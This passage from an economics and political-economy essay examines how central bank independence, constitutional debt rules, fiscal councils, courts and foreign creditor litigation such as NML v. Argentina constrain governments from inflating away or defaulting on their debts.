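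Delegation does raise C by itself, though, because it slows the government down. A finance minister can order an interest-rate cut in an afternoon, but repealing a central bank law takes weeks of public debate. Workers who follow that debate will ask for higher wages before the inflation arrives, so the government loses the benefit of surprising them. This delay protects long promises less than short ones. Workers who renegotiate their wages every year can adjust, but someone holding a thirty-year bond at a fixed interest rate can sell only at a price that already reflects the expected inflation. The government can therefore announce its plans openly and still shrink the real value of what it owes.

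### What happened to inflation

If McCallum were entirely right, a country's central bank law would make no difference to its inflation. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti built the best-known index for testing this in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on sixteen points, including how governments appoint and dismiss the governor, who decides policy, and the limits on lending to the state, which make up half the score.

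In rich countries, inflation was lower where the central bank had more legal independence. This was not true in developing countries, but there more frequent turnover of central bank governors did predict higher inflation. Argentina had the highest turnover in the sample, with a new governor about every thirteen months. The causation may run both ways, since a government may also sack its governor because inflation is high.

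Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). From 1955 to 1988, inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. Growth and unemployment were no worse in the countries with independent banks, which fits the theory's claim that governments get no lasting gain in output from inflation. The results fit Rogoff's theory less well, because it predicts more volatile output under conservative central bankers, and output was no less stable in those countries.

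A sample of sixteen countries can't establish much about cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other lenders who hate inflation lobby for both independent central banks and low inflation, so their influence may explain both. In *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998), he also tested whether credibility explains the link. If people believe an independent central bank, it should be able to bring inflation down with less unemployment, because wages will adjust as soon as it announces its plan. Posen found that disinflation caused no less unemployment in countries with independent central banks. Independence may therefore lower inflation even if nobody believes the promise at first, because an independent central banker can simply keep interest rates high until prices rise more slowly.

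In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson compared the same countries before and after central bank reform, which removes the influence of any national traits that stay constant. They also sorted the countries by how much courts, legislatures and other bodies restrained the executive. Inflation fell after reform mainly in countries with moderate restraints. Where restraints were strong, policy had mostly been reasonable already, and where they were weak, rulers ignored the new law. They also found signs of a "seesaw", in which public spending rose after a successful reform. Politicians who could no longer win support with easy money apparently used spending instead, which is evasion in the sense used earlier.

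Turkey shows that a weakly restrained executive can undermine a good law. The country gave its central bank strong independence in 2001, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third two days after a large rate rise. Inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

Newer data cover far more countries. Davide Romelli's *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024) catalogues 370 reforms in 155 countries over a century and finds that governments have, on balance, kept strengthening independence since the 2008 financial crisis. Ana Carolina Garriga has scored the central bank laws of some 190 countries from 1970 onwards. Using those data, she and Cesar Rodriguez found in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing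 countries, and more strongly in the more democratic ones. This revises the pessimistic result of 1992, but is consistent with the view of Acemoglu and his co-authors that the law needs support from other institutions.

Indexes of central bank independence based on laws miss informal pressure, such as a president's phone calls. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel compiled records of more than 800 personal contacts between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Many contacts are harmless, so Drechsel separated pressure from ordinary conversation by using the well-documented period before the 1972 election, when Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money. He estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, sustained for six months, raises the price level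 by about 7 percent over a decade, with no clear gain in output. The estimate relies heavily on one president in one inflationary decade. Still, the Fed had the same legal protection under Nixon as under Clinton, so the law alone can't explain the difference.

### Argentina's currency board

Under a currency board, nobody sets monetary policy. The board issues local money only against foreign reserves and exchanges the two at a fixed rate on demand. It can't print money to cover a deficit or rescue a bank, and local interest rates follow those of the country whose currency it has chosen.

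Argentina adopted a version of a currency board in April 1991. Prices had risen by more than 3,000 percent in 1989 and 2,300 percent in 1990, and the government had forced savers to swap most of their fixed-term deposits for ten-year bonds. President Carlos Menem's economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, fixed the currency to the dollar, and from 1992 one peso was worth one dollar. His Convertibility Law required the central bank to back the money it issued with reserves, although some of those could be the Argentine government's own dollar bonds. By 1994 inflation was about 4 percent.

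A simple majority in Congress could have repealed the law, so its formal C was low. People still believed the promise, partly because anyone could test it by trying to exchange pesos for dollars, so a breach would have been obvious within hours. Families and firms also began to borrow in dollars. Most of them earned pesos, so a devaluation would have ruined them, and each new dollar mortgage added a voter who wanted the exchange rate to hold. Levinson describes this kind of investment in an institution.

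The first serious test came when Mexico devalued in December 1994. Argentine banks lost almost a fifth of their deposits and unemployment passed 18 percent, but the government kept the exchange rate fixed, and voters re-elected Menem in May 1995. Banks still charged more for peso loans than for dollar loans throughout the decade because they never ruled out a devaluation.

Argentina fell into recession in 1998. Brazil, its largest trading partner, let its currency fall in January 1999, while the dollar rose and the peso, which was pegged to it, rose too. Argentina could become competitive again only through falling wages and prices, which took years and made every debt harder to repay. G was growing, but so was the damage a devaluation would do, because of the dollar debts. Governments therefore postponed devaluation and added further promises. In August 2001 Congress passed a law declaring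 bank deposits untouchable. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, and the state defaulted on its bonds. Congress ended convertibility in January 2002. Banks had to convert dollar deposits into pesos at 1.4 pesos to the dollar, although a dollar soon cost more than three. Output fell by about 11 percent that year.

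Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on the currency board. Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, blamed mostly loose budgets in *Argentina and the Fund* (2002). Steve Hanke, who advises governments on currency boards, argues that Argentina's central bank kept too much discretion for the arrangement to count as a real currency board. Estonia's experience partly supports both views. It kept its currency board when output fell about 14 percent in 2009 and gave it up only to join the euro in 2011. But Estonia had hardly any public debt, and its government could tell people when the hardship would end.

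Rigid rules can hold if the state can survive the bad years they bring. Argentina's rule made no exception for a shock such as Brazil's devaluation, and the dollar borrowing that made the promise believable also made a gradual exit nearly impossible. This is the overcommitment that Law warned about, and much of the loss fell on the people to whom the government had made the promise. Savers would probably have lost less under a rule that allowed a limited devaluation in 1999.

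### Trump v. Cook

The Federal Reserve relies on delegation. Its seven governors serve staggered terms of fourteen years, and a president may dismiss them only "for cause". No president tried to dismiss a governor until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced he had fired Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038. He accused her of making false statements on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies the accusation. He had also been demanding lower interest rates. A district court ordered that she stay in office while her lawsuit proceeded.

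On 29 June 2026, the day the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, it refused by five votes to four to let him remove Cook in the meantime. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), he reached these conclusions:

- Courts may review whether a president really had cause.
- The threshold for cause is "substantial", so a president can't use any old misstep as a pretext for finding a more agreeable governor.
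- Before firing a governor, the president must tell her the charges and the evidence and let her respond, though perhaps only in writing.
- A court may keep her in office while the case continues.
- Congress had the power to give governors this protection.

Roberts supports the last point with history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless. Roberts writes that Congress realised it would have "to tie its own hands", so it created a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States (1791) followed the same plan, and the president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second (1816). Roberts sees the Fed as the successor to these banks.

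The First and Second Banks of the United States both had charters that expired, so their opponents never had to win a vote for repeal. Congress let the first charter lapse in 1811, and Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second in 1832. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also began with twenty-year charters, but Congress made those permanent in 1927, so opponents would now have to pass a law to abolish the banks.

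Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the day's two rulings. In the other case the Court had classified enforcing the law against private parties as executive work, and the Fed does such work when it supervises and punishes banks. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. Roberts replied that what matters is keeping monetary policy free of political interference, and that Congress might not be able to give the Fed new powers that have little to do with it. He did not explain why the Fed's existing power over banks qualifies for the exception.

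Barrett's criticism is hard to answer on the law. The majority's practical reason was that it would not "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions. Reliance on a long-standing arrangement had not protected the trade commissioners that same morning. The difference may well be that undermining the Fed would have frightened markets at once. If so, part of the Fed's protection comes from P, and an institution whose collapse would hurt only a few people can't expect the same treatment.

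The five-to-four vote is a poor guide to how secure the protection's constitutional standing is. Trump's lawyers had conceded that it was constitutional, so neither side argued the question. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas called the protection unconstitutional. Barrett, and Samuel Alito with Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly that the Court had decided too much too early. Congress can still make dismissal harder by listing the permitted causes, or drop the protection altogether (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026).

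### The second attempt

The Court left Trump free to try again to fire Cook with a proper procedure, and by August the White House had told her that he was considering it, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" and ordered it to hold a closed four-hour hearing two days after the congressional elections, as The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports. Roberts's opinion had mentioned a committee of that name, which President Taft used to investigate two officials more than a century ago. Trump chose his top economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the head of another agency, also his appointee, for his committee.

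Cook's lawyers first welcomed the chance to clear her name, but in November they said she would not take part. They called the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision" in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The White House had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* gives the hearing's new date as 14 December. Both sides have asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

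A hearing before three of the president's own appointees is only a small obstacle for him, so the right to be heard adds little to C by itself. The requirement of a substantial cause could add much more, but only if judges later examine the basis for the committee's findings. Cook has certainly gained time. She was still in office more than fifteen months after Trump's first letter, and in September she voted with the majority to raise interest rates.

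The administration has also tried other ways to influence the Fed. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, revealed that prosecutors had demanded documents from the Fed in a criminal investigation of his testimony about a building renovation. In March a federal judge, James Boasberg, threw out the demands, finding that their main purpose was "to harass and pressure Powell" into cutting rates or resigning (CBS News, *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve*). Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican on the committee that handles Fed nominations, refused to support any Trump nominee until the investigation closed. It closed, and the attorney general said in October that he would not reopen it (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*).

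Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, replaced Powell as chairman of the Federal Reserve in May. Powell was still protected by his separate term as a governor. That term runs until January 2028, and by staying on he has denied Trump a seat to fill, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*. A seat on the board of governors carries more influence than one of the twelve votes on interest rates, because the board also approves the presidents of the regional banks, five of whom vote at any time.

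So far the pressure has not produced lower rates. The September rise, to about 3.9 percent, was the first in three years, and in early December investors expected another within days. Trump said Warsh should have voted against the September rise, but blamed the rest of the committee. The two men have spoken several times since May, and The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that calls Trump has revealed do not appear in the Fed's published calendars. Drechsel's method depends on records of such contacts, so a future version of his study would miss undisclosed calls.

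The Republicans lost control of Congress in November, partly because of high prices. From January, a Senate with a different majority will have to confirm any new governor. Trump could still fire Cook after that if the courts accept his reasons, but he would gain less because he could not be sure of replacing her with someone who would vote to cut rates.

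## Domestic institutions that guard against default

An independent central bank can stop a government from shrinking its debts through inflation, but the government can still refuse to pay them. As Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) observed, creditors cannot seize the assets of a state that defaults, so how much they lend depends on what the state will later choose to repay. Most states still repay most of their debts.

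### Why states repay when nobody can force them

Eaton and Gersovitz offered the standard explanation in *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981). States borrow to get through recessions and to invest before the tax revenue arrives. If lenders refuse to deal with a defaulter, a state repays today's loan so that it can borrow again. In the inequality G < C + P, G is the debt the state would avoid repaying by defaulting, and P is the value of the future credit it would lose.

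Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, replied that a state that can save abroad does not need future credit. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe simplify the argument in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review* (1997). Suppose, with invented figures, that every other year a state can invest 100 million in a project that yields 150 million a year later. The state starts with no money, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The table shows what happens each time the project pays out.

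| In millions | State that always repays | State that defaults once, then saves |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of the project | 150 | 150 |
| Payment to lenders | 110 | 0 |
| Deposit in a foreign bank | 0 | 90.9 |
| Left to spend | 40 | 59.1 |
| Source of the next 100 million | A new loan | The deposit, with interest |

The defaulter has 19.1 million more to spend every two years, forever. At 10 percent interest, that stream is worth 110 million today, which equals the debt it refused to pay. Lenders can work this out, so they never make the first loan.

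The general proof starts from the moment when the state's debt is largest in present value. From then on the state pays its lenders more than it receives from them, so it would do better to default and put those payments into its own account abroad. A state that borrows to protect itself against bad harvests can instead default and buy insurance abroad, paying in advance. The foreign banks and insurers honor these contracts because their own courts enforce them.

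This argument fails if creditors can get foreign courts to seize the deposits, and Bulow and Rogoff think such legal rights explain most real lending to poorer countries. They prove that debt cannot exceed the present value of the penalties creditors can impose, and that a good repayment record does not raise that limit. They also cite historical studies in which a country's access to credit depended on its trade and income rather than on whether it had repaid earlier loans.

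Cole and Kehoe accept the proof but deny that lending therefore requires legal sanctions. Suppose the same state employs skilled workers who produce 33 million a year and are paid 20 million after they have done the work. If the workers would leave for good after seeing the state cheat its bankers, a default would cost it 13 million a year from the following year on, a loss worth 130 million today. Defaulting would save the state 110 million in debt and 20 million in unpaid wages, which also comes to 130 million, so its reputation is just enough to support the loan.

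The other relationship has to last. A second loan or a shared oil field that will run dry wouldn't help, because the state could wait until the relationship was worth little and then default. The workers must also take the default as a warning that the state may break its promises to them. If they don't, no lending is possible, and the model allows that outcome too. Cole and Kehoe defend the outcome in which workers heed the warning by supposing that people see a small chance that the government is honest by nature, so that breaking any promise proves it is not.

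Both sides of this debate treat the state as a single decision-maker. Domestic institutions divide the decision to default, so that it needs the consent of people who would lose from it.

### Lenders with a veto

One loan shows why lenders distrusted the English Crown before 1688. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid nothing for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority in 1624, and did not repay the loan until 1628.

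North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the settlement after 1688 made it much harder for the English Crown to break its promises to lenders. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. For each long-term loan, Parliament set aside a specific new tax to pay the interest. From 1694 the Bank of England, which the government's lenders owned, handled the government's loan accounts. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have to stop paying out the government's money.

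Parliament could in principle have cheated lenders itself, but North and Weingast argue that having to share power restrained it. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, the Lords had to agree, and independent judges heard disputes.

Before the revolution, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at rates between 6 and 30 percent. It paid 14 percent on its first large long-term loan in 1693, 8 percent in 1698, 5 percent in 1721 and 3 percent in 1731. Meanwhile, its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or roughly 40 percent of national income. When a borrower can borrow much more at a lower rate, its lenders usually consider it safer than before.

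Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, object that investors do not seem to have rewarded the new constitution quickly, since British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and moved with Dutch ones. The City of London's own government was already borrowing at about 4 percent by 1680, close to the rate in Amsterdam. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, suggests that changes in the city's financial markets had helped lower the cost of capital before the revolution.

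These findings count against the idea that a new constitution reassures lenders at once. They count less against the growth in lending, since no earlier English king had been able to borrow £16 million at any rate. But lenders may have been responding to the Crown's income as much as to the limits on its power. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that Parliament had given James II most of his revenue for life, whereas it granted William III the customs for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox measures this control as

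T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T),

where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament can let lapse, n is the number of years before it can do so, P is here the Crown's permanent revenue, and r is a discount rate of 10 percent. The result is 7 percent for James and 69 percent for William and his co-ruler, Mary. Parliament was more willing to vote taxes that it could soon withdraw, and by 1700 tax receipts had tripled from their average before the revolution. These short grants did not stop the Crown from breaking a promise. They meant that it would soon need money from the people it had cheated.

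Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, points out that landowners held most of the seats in Parliament, and therefore its veto. They paid the land tax that serviced the debt, so they could gain from a default. Financiers held only 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the Commons. They were safe from default while the Whig party was strong, because Whig landowners voted to pay the debt in return for the financiers' support on religion, the royal succession and war with France. The Tories disliked both the debt and the land tax.

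The Tories took over the ministry in the summer of 1710 and won a landslide in October. Bank of England shares fell by 20 percent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it forced holders of its short-term navy debts to exchange them for shares in the new South Sea Company. Parliament, which was supposed to protect lenders, approved this change to the terms of their loans. North and Weingast's list of selected loans has none between 1707 and 1721, so it does not show this setback.

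Stasavage estimates that full Whig control of Parliament went with interest rates about 2 percentage points lower than full Tory control. He had data on few loans, and war also pushed rates up, although that war had begun eight years before the Tories won. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) dates the consolidation of the financial revolution to 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of one-party rule.

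A veto can even cause a default. If revenue falls and the state needs a new tax to pay its creditors, a body with a veto can prevent payment by blocking the tax. Stasavage also notes that in France in 1715 one proposal to limit the king's power was meant to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt. Lenders therefore gain from dividing power only if they or their allies hold part of it.

### Spain's Article 135

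Countries can use their constitutions to try to protect creditors regardless of which party governs. In the summer of 2011, as investors were selling Spanish bonds, Spain's two largest parties amended Article 135 of the constitution in about two weeks. The lower house approved the change by 316 votes to 5 on 2 September. The amendment gave payments on public debt "absolute priority" over other spending. Since 1978, the constitution had already treated the money for these payments as always included in the budget and forbidden parliament to strike it out.

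Automatic inclusion deals with the danger Stasavage describes, at least for the budget vote. Spanish politicians who cannot agree on a budget still have the authority to pay bondholders. In the United States, by contrast, the law caps federal debt, so either house of Congress could cause a default by doing nothing.

The priority rule is harder to rely on. It ranks claims on the state's money but doesn't provide any, and it would matter most when the government had to choose between paying bondholders and paying pensioners. A three-fifths vote in each house can amend the article. Pedro Sánchez voted for it in 2011, but three years later, as leader of the Socialists, he called for changing it to protect social spending too. When he became prime minister in 2018, he was far short of the votes needed to do so.

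Investors did not seem reassured. The yield on ten-year Spanish bonds was about 5 percent when the amendment passed, came close to 7 percent that November and exceeded 7.5 percent in July 2012. It fell after the president of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The amendment's effect is hard to isolate because Spain's banks were failing and its economy was shrinking. Investors also feared that Spain would leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency, and a right to be paid first offers little protection against that.

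### Germany's debt brake

Limits on borrowing reduce G, since a state with little debt has little to gain by defaulting. Germany added such a limit, called the debt brake, to its constitution in 2009. It limited the federal deficit to 0.35 percent of national income, after adjusting for economic conditions, and allowed the sixteen states no deficit. If national income grows by 3 percent a year, including inflation, a government that always borrows the maximum will eventually have debt of about 12 percent of national income.

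A majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the borrowing limit in an emergency. They did so for the pandemic, and the government later moved €60 billion of unused borrowing rights into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer in a case brought by the opposition Christian Democrats. It held that the government had not shown how the spending related to the emergency and could not save emergency borrowing rights for later years. The ruling left a gap in the budget, and a dispute over how to fill it helped to break up the governing coalition a year later.

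Germany's Christian Democrats promised to keep the debt brake and won the election of February 2025. Within two weeks their leader, Friedrich Merz, agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it, because he doubted that the United States would go on defending Europe. In the newly elected Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left would hold 216 of the 630 seats, enough to block a constitutional amendment. The old Bundestag kept its powers until the new one met on 25 March, and the Constitutional Court refused to stop it from voting. On 18 March the old Bundestag approved the change by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed.

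The amendment exempts most defence spending above 1 percent of national income, allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure, and lets the states borrow a little. Merz needed the Greens as well as the Social Democrats, and had to promise €100 billion of the fund for climate spending to win the Greens' support. That concession is a fair example of C. P was lower than usual because many of the members who voted had just lost their seats or were retiring, so voters could no longer punish them.

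German ten-year yields rose by about 0.3 percentage points the day after Merz announced the plan, one of the largest daily rises in decades. Most investors expected more bonds and faster growth, and few feared a default. Through the debt brake, Germany had promised them low debt, which is a different promise from repayment, and it broke neither its contracts nor its law. But anyone who had relied on the limit itself had about two weeks' warning. Critics of the brake would add that it had held back repairs to railways and bridges for years, so pressure to loosen it had grown while it appeared to be working.

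### Councils that can only report

Many governments have also set up a fiscal council, an independent body that forecasts the public finances and says whether the government is keeping to its own rules. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2022), by Hamid Davoodi and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, counted such councils in 49 countries at the end of 2021. Most cannot block anything, but they make a breach easier to see, which raises P if voters or lenders care about it.

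Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility had its clearest effect when the government bypassed it. In September 2022 the finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced unfunded tax cuts of about £45 billion a year without letting the office publish a forecast. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and long-term borrowing costs rose so fast that the Bank of England had to buy government bonds. Forced bond sales by pension funds made the rise in borrowing costs much worse, so the missing forecast explains only part of it. Kwarteng lost his job within weeks, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation soon afterwards. A 2024 law lets the office publish an assessment of any large tax or spending measure even if ministers do not ask for one.

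A government with a secure majority can get rid of its fiscal council. Hungary's first fiscal council criticised the Orbán government's budget plans in 2010. By the end of the year, parliament had taken away its staff and nearly all its money, and the Budget Council took its place.

### Whether rules and councils change behaviour

Countries with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, but careful governments are also more likely to adopt rules. Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter reviewed 30 studies in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018) and found that the apparent effect of rules is weaker in studies that try to correct for this. In *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (2020), Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud used the rules of neighbouring countries to isolate the part of a country's decision to adopt rules that does not come from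 its own budget habits. The average effect disappeared, although well-designed rules still appeared to improve budgets.

The best evidence that fiscal rules reduce deficits comes from Italian towns. In 1999 Italy limited the deficits of all its municipalities, and in 2001 it exempted those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. In *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (2016), Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just above and just below that line, before and after the exemption. The exempt towns moved from balanced budgets to deficits of about 2 percent of their budgets, mostly by keeping taxes lower. The rule had therefore restrained them, but the national government could penalise towns that broke it, and nobody can do the same to a national parliament that breaks a limit it set for itself.

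National governments often evade their fiscal rules. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in *Over-Optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013) that governments whose deficits exceeded the European Union's limit of 3 percent of GDP tended to forecast a recovery that would bring them back under it. Forecasts were less biased where an independent body prepared them. Roel Beetsma and colleagues found in *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019) that countries with councils made more accurate forecasts and complied better with their rules. Here too, the governments that created councils may have been those that already intended to follow the rules. Davoodi and colleagues conclude that the rules were usefully flexible during the pandemic but had not prevented a long rise in debt.

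Fiscal rules have a small effect on borrowing costs in normal times. James Poterba and Kim Rueben compared American states between 1973 and 1995 in *State Fiscal Institutions and the U.S. Municipal Bond Market* (1999). States with very strict rules against deficits paid 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points less interest than states with lax ones. States that limited their own power to raise taxes paid more, by about the same amount. Lenders apparently welcome limits on excessive borrowing but dislike limits that could keep a state from raising the money to repay.

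### Whether a state's own courts will hold it to a contract

A creditor can also sue the state, but under sovereign immunity the state must first consent. The United States has consented to most contract claims, and two Supreme Court cases show how much a creditor can gain from that.

During the First World War the American government sold bonds and promised to repay them in gold coin of a fixed value. In 1933 Congress cancelled all such gold clauses, and the following January President Franklin Roosevelt raised the price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. John Perry owned a $10,000 bond. The gold due on it was now worth $16,931, but the Treasury offered him $10,000 in paper money.

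In *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress had no power to cancel the government's own promise. He reasoned that the power to borrow money would be worth little if it included a power to alter the debt afterwards. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the cancellation was invalid for government bonds. Perry still received nothing extra, because five of the nine held that he had suffered no loss. The law by then prohibited private citizens from holding or exporting gold coin, so he could not have sold the gold at the world price. Prices had also fallen enough that $10,000 bought at least as much as before.

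This reasoning is weak because the government itself had banned the use of gold. The ban reduced the value of the government's promise, and the Court then measured Perry's loss by the reduced value. Roosevelt had drafted a radio address announcing that he would not comply with a ruling for the bondholders. Whether or not the justices expected this, they avoided an order that the president might have ignored. Levinson raises this problem about courts, which have no soldiers to enforce their rulings. In August 1935 Congress withdrew its consent to further lawsuits over the gold clauses. Lenders imposed little penalty either, since the Treasury went on borrowing at less than 3 percent, although safe investments were scarce during the Depression.

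*United States v. Winstar* (1996) had the opposite result. In the 1980s hundreds of American savings banks were failing, and regulators lacked the money to repay depositors, so they persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyer count much of the gap between the failed bank's debts and its assets as if it were capital, and write it off over several decades. Congress banned the practice in 1989. Three institutions that had relied on it sued, two of them after regulators had seized their banks for having too little capital.

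The government argued that no agency could contract away Congress's power to change banking law. Justice David Souter replied in the main opinion that the contracts did not limit this power. The regulators had promised to bear the cost if the rules changed, much as an insurer promises to pay for fire damage without promising that there will be no fire. Seven of the nine justices found the government liable for the damage caused by the change in law.

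Damages add to P. If they cover the other side's full loss, the government profits from a breach only when its gain exceeds that loss. In *Perry* the damages were zero, so the Court's declaration that the promise was binding did not change the calculation. In *Winstar* they were substantial but slow and uncertain. One of the three plaintiffs, Glendale Federal, won $909 million at trial in 1999, lost that award on appeal, and secured $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after the breach.

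The difference in stakes probably mattered as much as the difference in legal reasoning. Paying the savings banks cost the government a few billion dollars at most, while enforcing the gold clauses would have added 69 percent to what it owed on every gold bond and upset its whole monetary policy. A state's own courts are thus more dependable when G is modest. They also depend on the legislature to fund the payments they order. Since 1956 a standing fund has paid most judgments against the United States without a separate vote, but Congress created that fund by ordinary law and could close it the same way.

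## Security held outside the state's reach

John Perry lost the gold value of his bond because the same government made the promise, changed the law on gold and appointed the judges who measured his loss. Lenders can guard against this by insisting, before they lend, that someone abroad control the court, the cash or the penalty. This raises C or P in the inequality G < C + P without relying on anyone the government can outvote or dismiss.

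### Foreign law and foreign courts

Every bond contract names the law that governs it. If that is the borrower's own law, its parliament can rewrite the contract by statute. Greece's parliament did this in February 2012, when Greek law governed more than four-fifths of the government's bonds. It let a large majority of the holders of those bonds accept new terms on behalf of everyone, and they lost 53.5 percent of the face value. Parliament could not do this to bonds under foreign law, and many of their holders refused the new terms. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign defaults in court*, report that Greece has been repaying these holdouts, whose bonds came to €6.4 billion, in full. That was only about 3 percent of the debt Greece sought to restructure, so paying was probably cheaper than years of lawsuits.

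Foreign law is of little use unless a foreign court will hear the case. For most of history foreign courts would not, because sovereign immunity was close to absolute. Laws passed by the United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 removed immunity for a state's commercial dealings, and in 1992 the American Supreme Court held that selling bonds abroad counts as commercial activity. Most borrowing states also waive their immunity in the contract.

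A creditor who wins in court then faces a second immunity, which protects the state's property. American courts let creditors seize only assets in the United States that the state uses commercially, which rules out embassies and warships. A separate rule protects most central bank reserves. Creditors have nevertheless tried to seize presidential aeroplanes and Argentine dinosaur fossils on display in Europe. Most attempts failed in court, but they can still do damage. In the Republic of Congo, creditors who held less than $500 million of debt disrupted the country's oil exports for years.

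### What the lawsuits achieve

Schumacher and colleagues went through more than 10,000 pages of court records to measure the effect of such cases. They found 158 disputes between 1976 and 2010 in which banks, funds and other institutions sued 34 defaulting states, nearly all of them in American or British courts. Fifty of them arose from Argentina's 2001 default. Fewer than a tenth of debt crises led to lawsuits in the 1980s and early 1990s, but about half did in later years, after hedge funds began to buy defaulted debt cheaply and sue for the full amount.

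| Outcome | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Settlement out of court | 85 |
| State paid a judgment | 10 |
| Creditor failed | 14 |
| Still pending | 26 |
| Unknown | 23 |

Creditors therefore use a judgment mainly to bargain. Their best threat is to interfere with new borrowing, since a state that sells bonds in New York must move the money through New York. In years when creditors sued and tried to seize assets, governments' foreign borrowing fell almost to zero. Between 2000 and 2010, no government facing such a lawsuit in London or New York sold a bond in either place.

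The lawsuits may not have caused all of that fall. A companion study, *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2015), found that creditors are more likely to sue after large restructurings and heavy losses, which would frighten new lenders anyway. The later study therefore controls for the size of the losses and the depth of the crisis, and the effect remains. Companies in the same countries also kept borrowing abroad, which suggests that lenders had not given up on those countries altogether, though they might still have lost trust in the governments. If the later study is right, some of the pressure to repay that reputation models attribute to lenders' memories of past defaults comes from courts.

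### NML Capital v. Argentina

After its default in 2001, Argentina offered its creditors new bonds worth about a third of the old ones. By 2010, holders of about 93 percent of the debt had accepted. NML Capital, which belongs to the American hedge fund Elliott, had bought old bonds at a discount and refused the offer. New York law governed the bonds and Argentina had waived its immunity, so NML won judgments easily, but it could collect almost nothing. In October 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship. An international tribunal ordered the ship's release that December.

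Argentina had meanwhile used a commitment device of its own, a "lock law" that its Congress passed in 2005 to bar the government from reopening its offer to creditors. The law was meant to stop creditors from holding out for a better offer. Congress then suspended it so that the government could make a second offer in 2010, which confirmed that Congress could undo its own commitment.

NML's lawyers found a stronger weapon in a standard clause promising that the old bonds would rank equally with Argentina's other debts. It worked in stages:

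1. In December 2011 a federal judge in New York, Thomas Griesa, held that Argentina had broken the clause by paying the new bonds and not the old.
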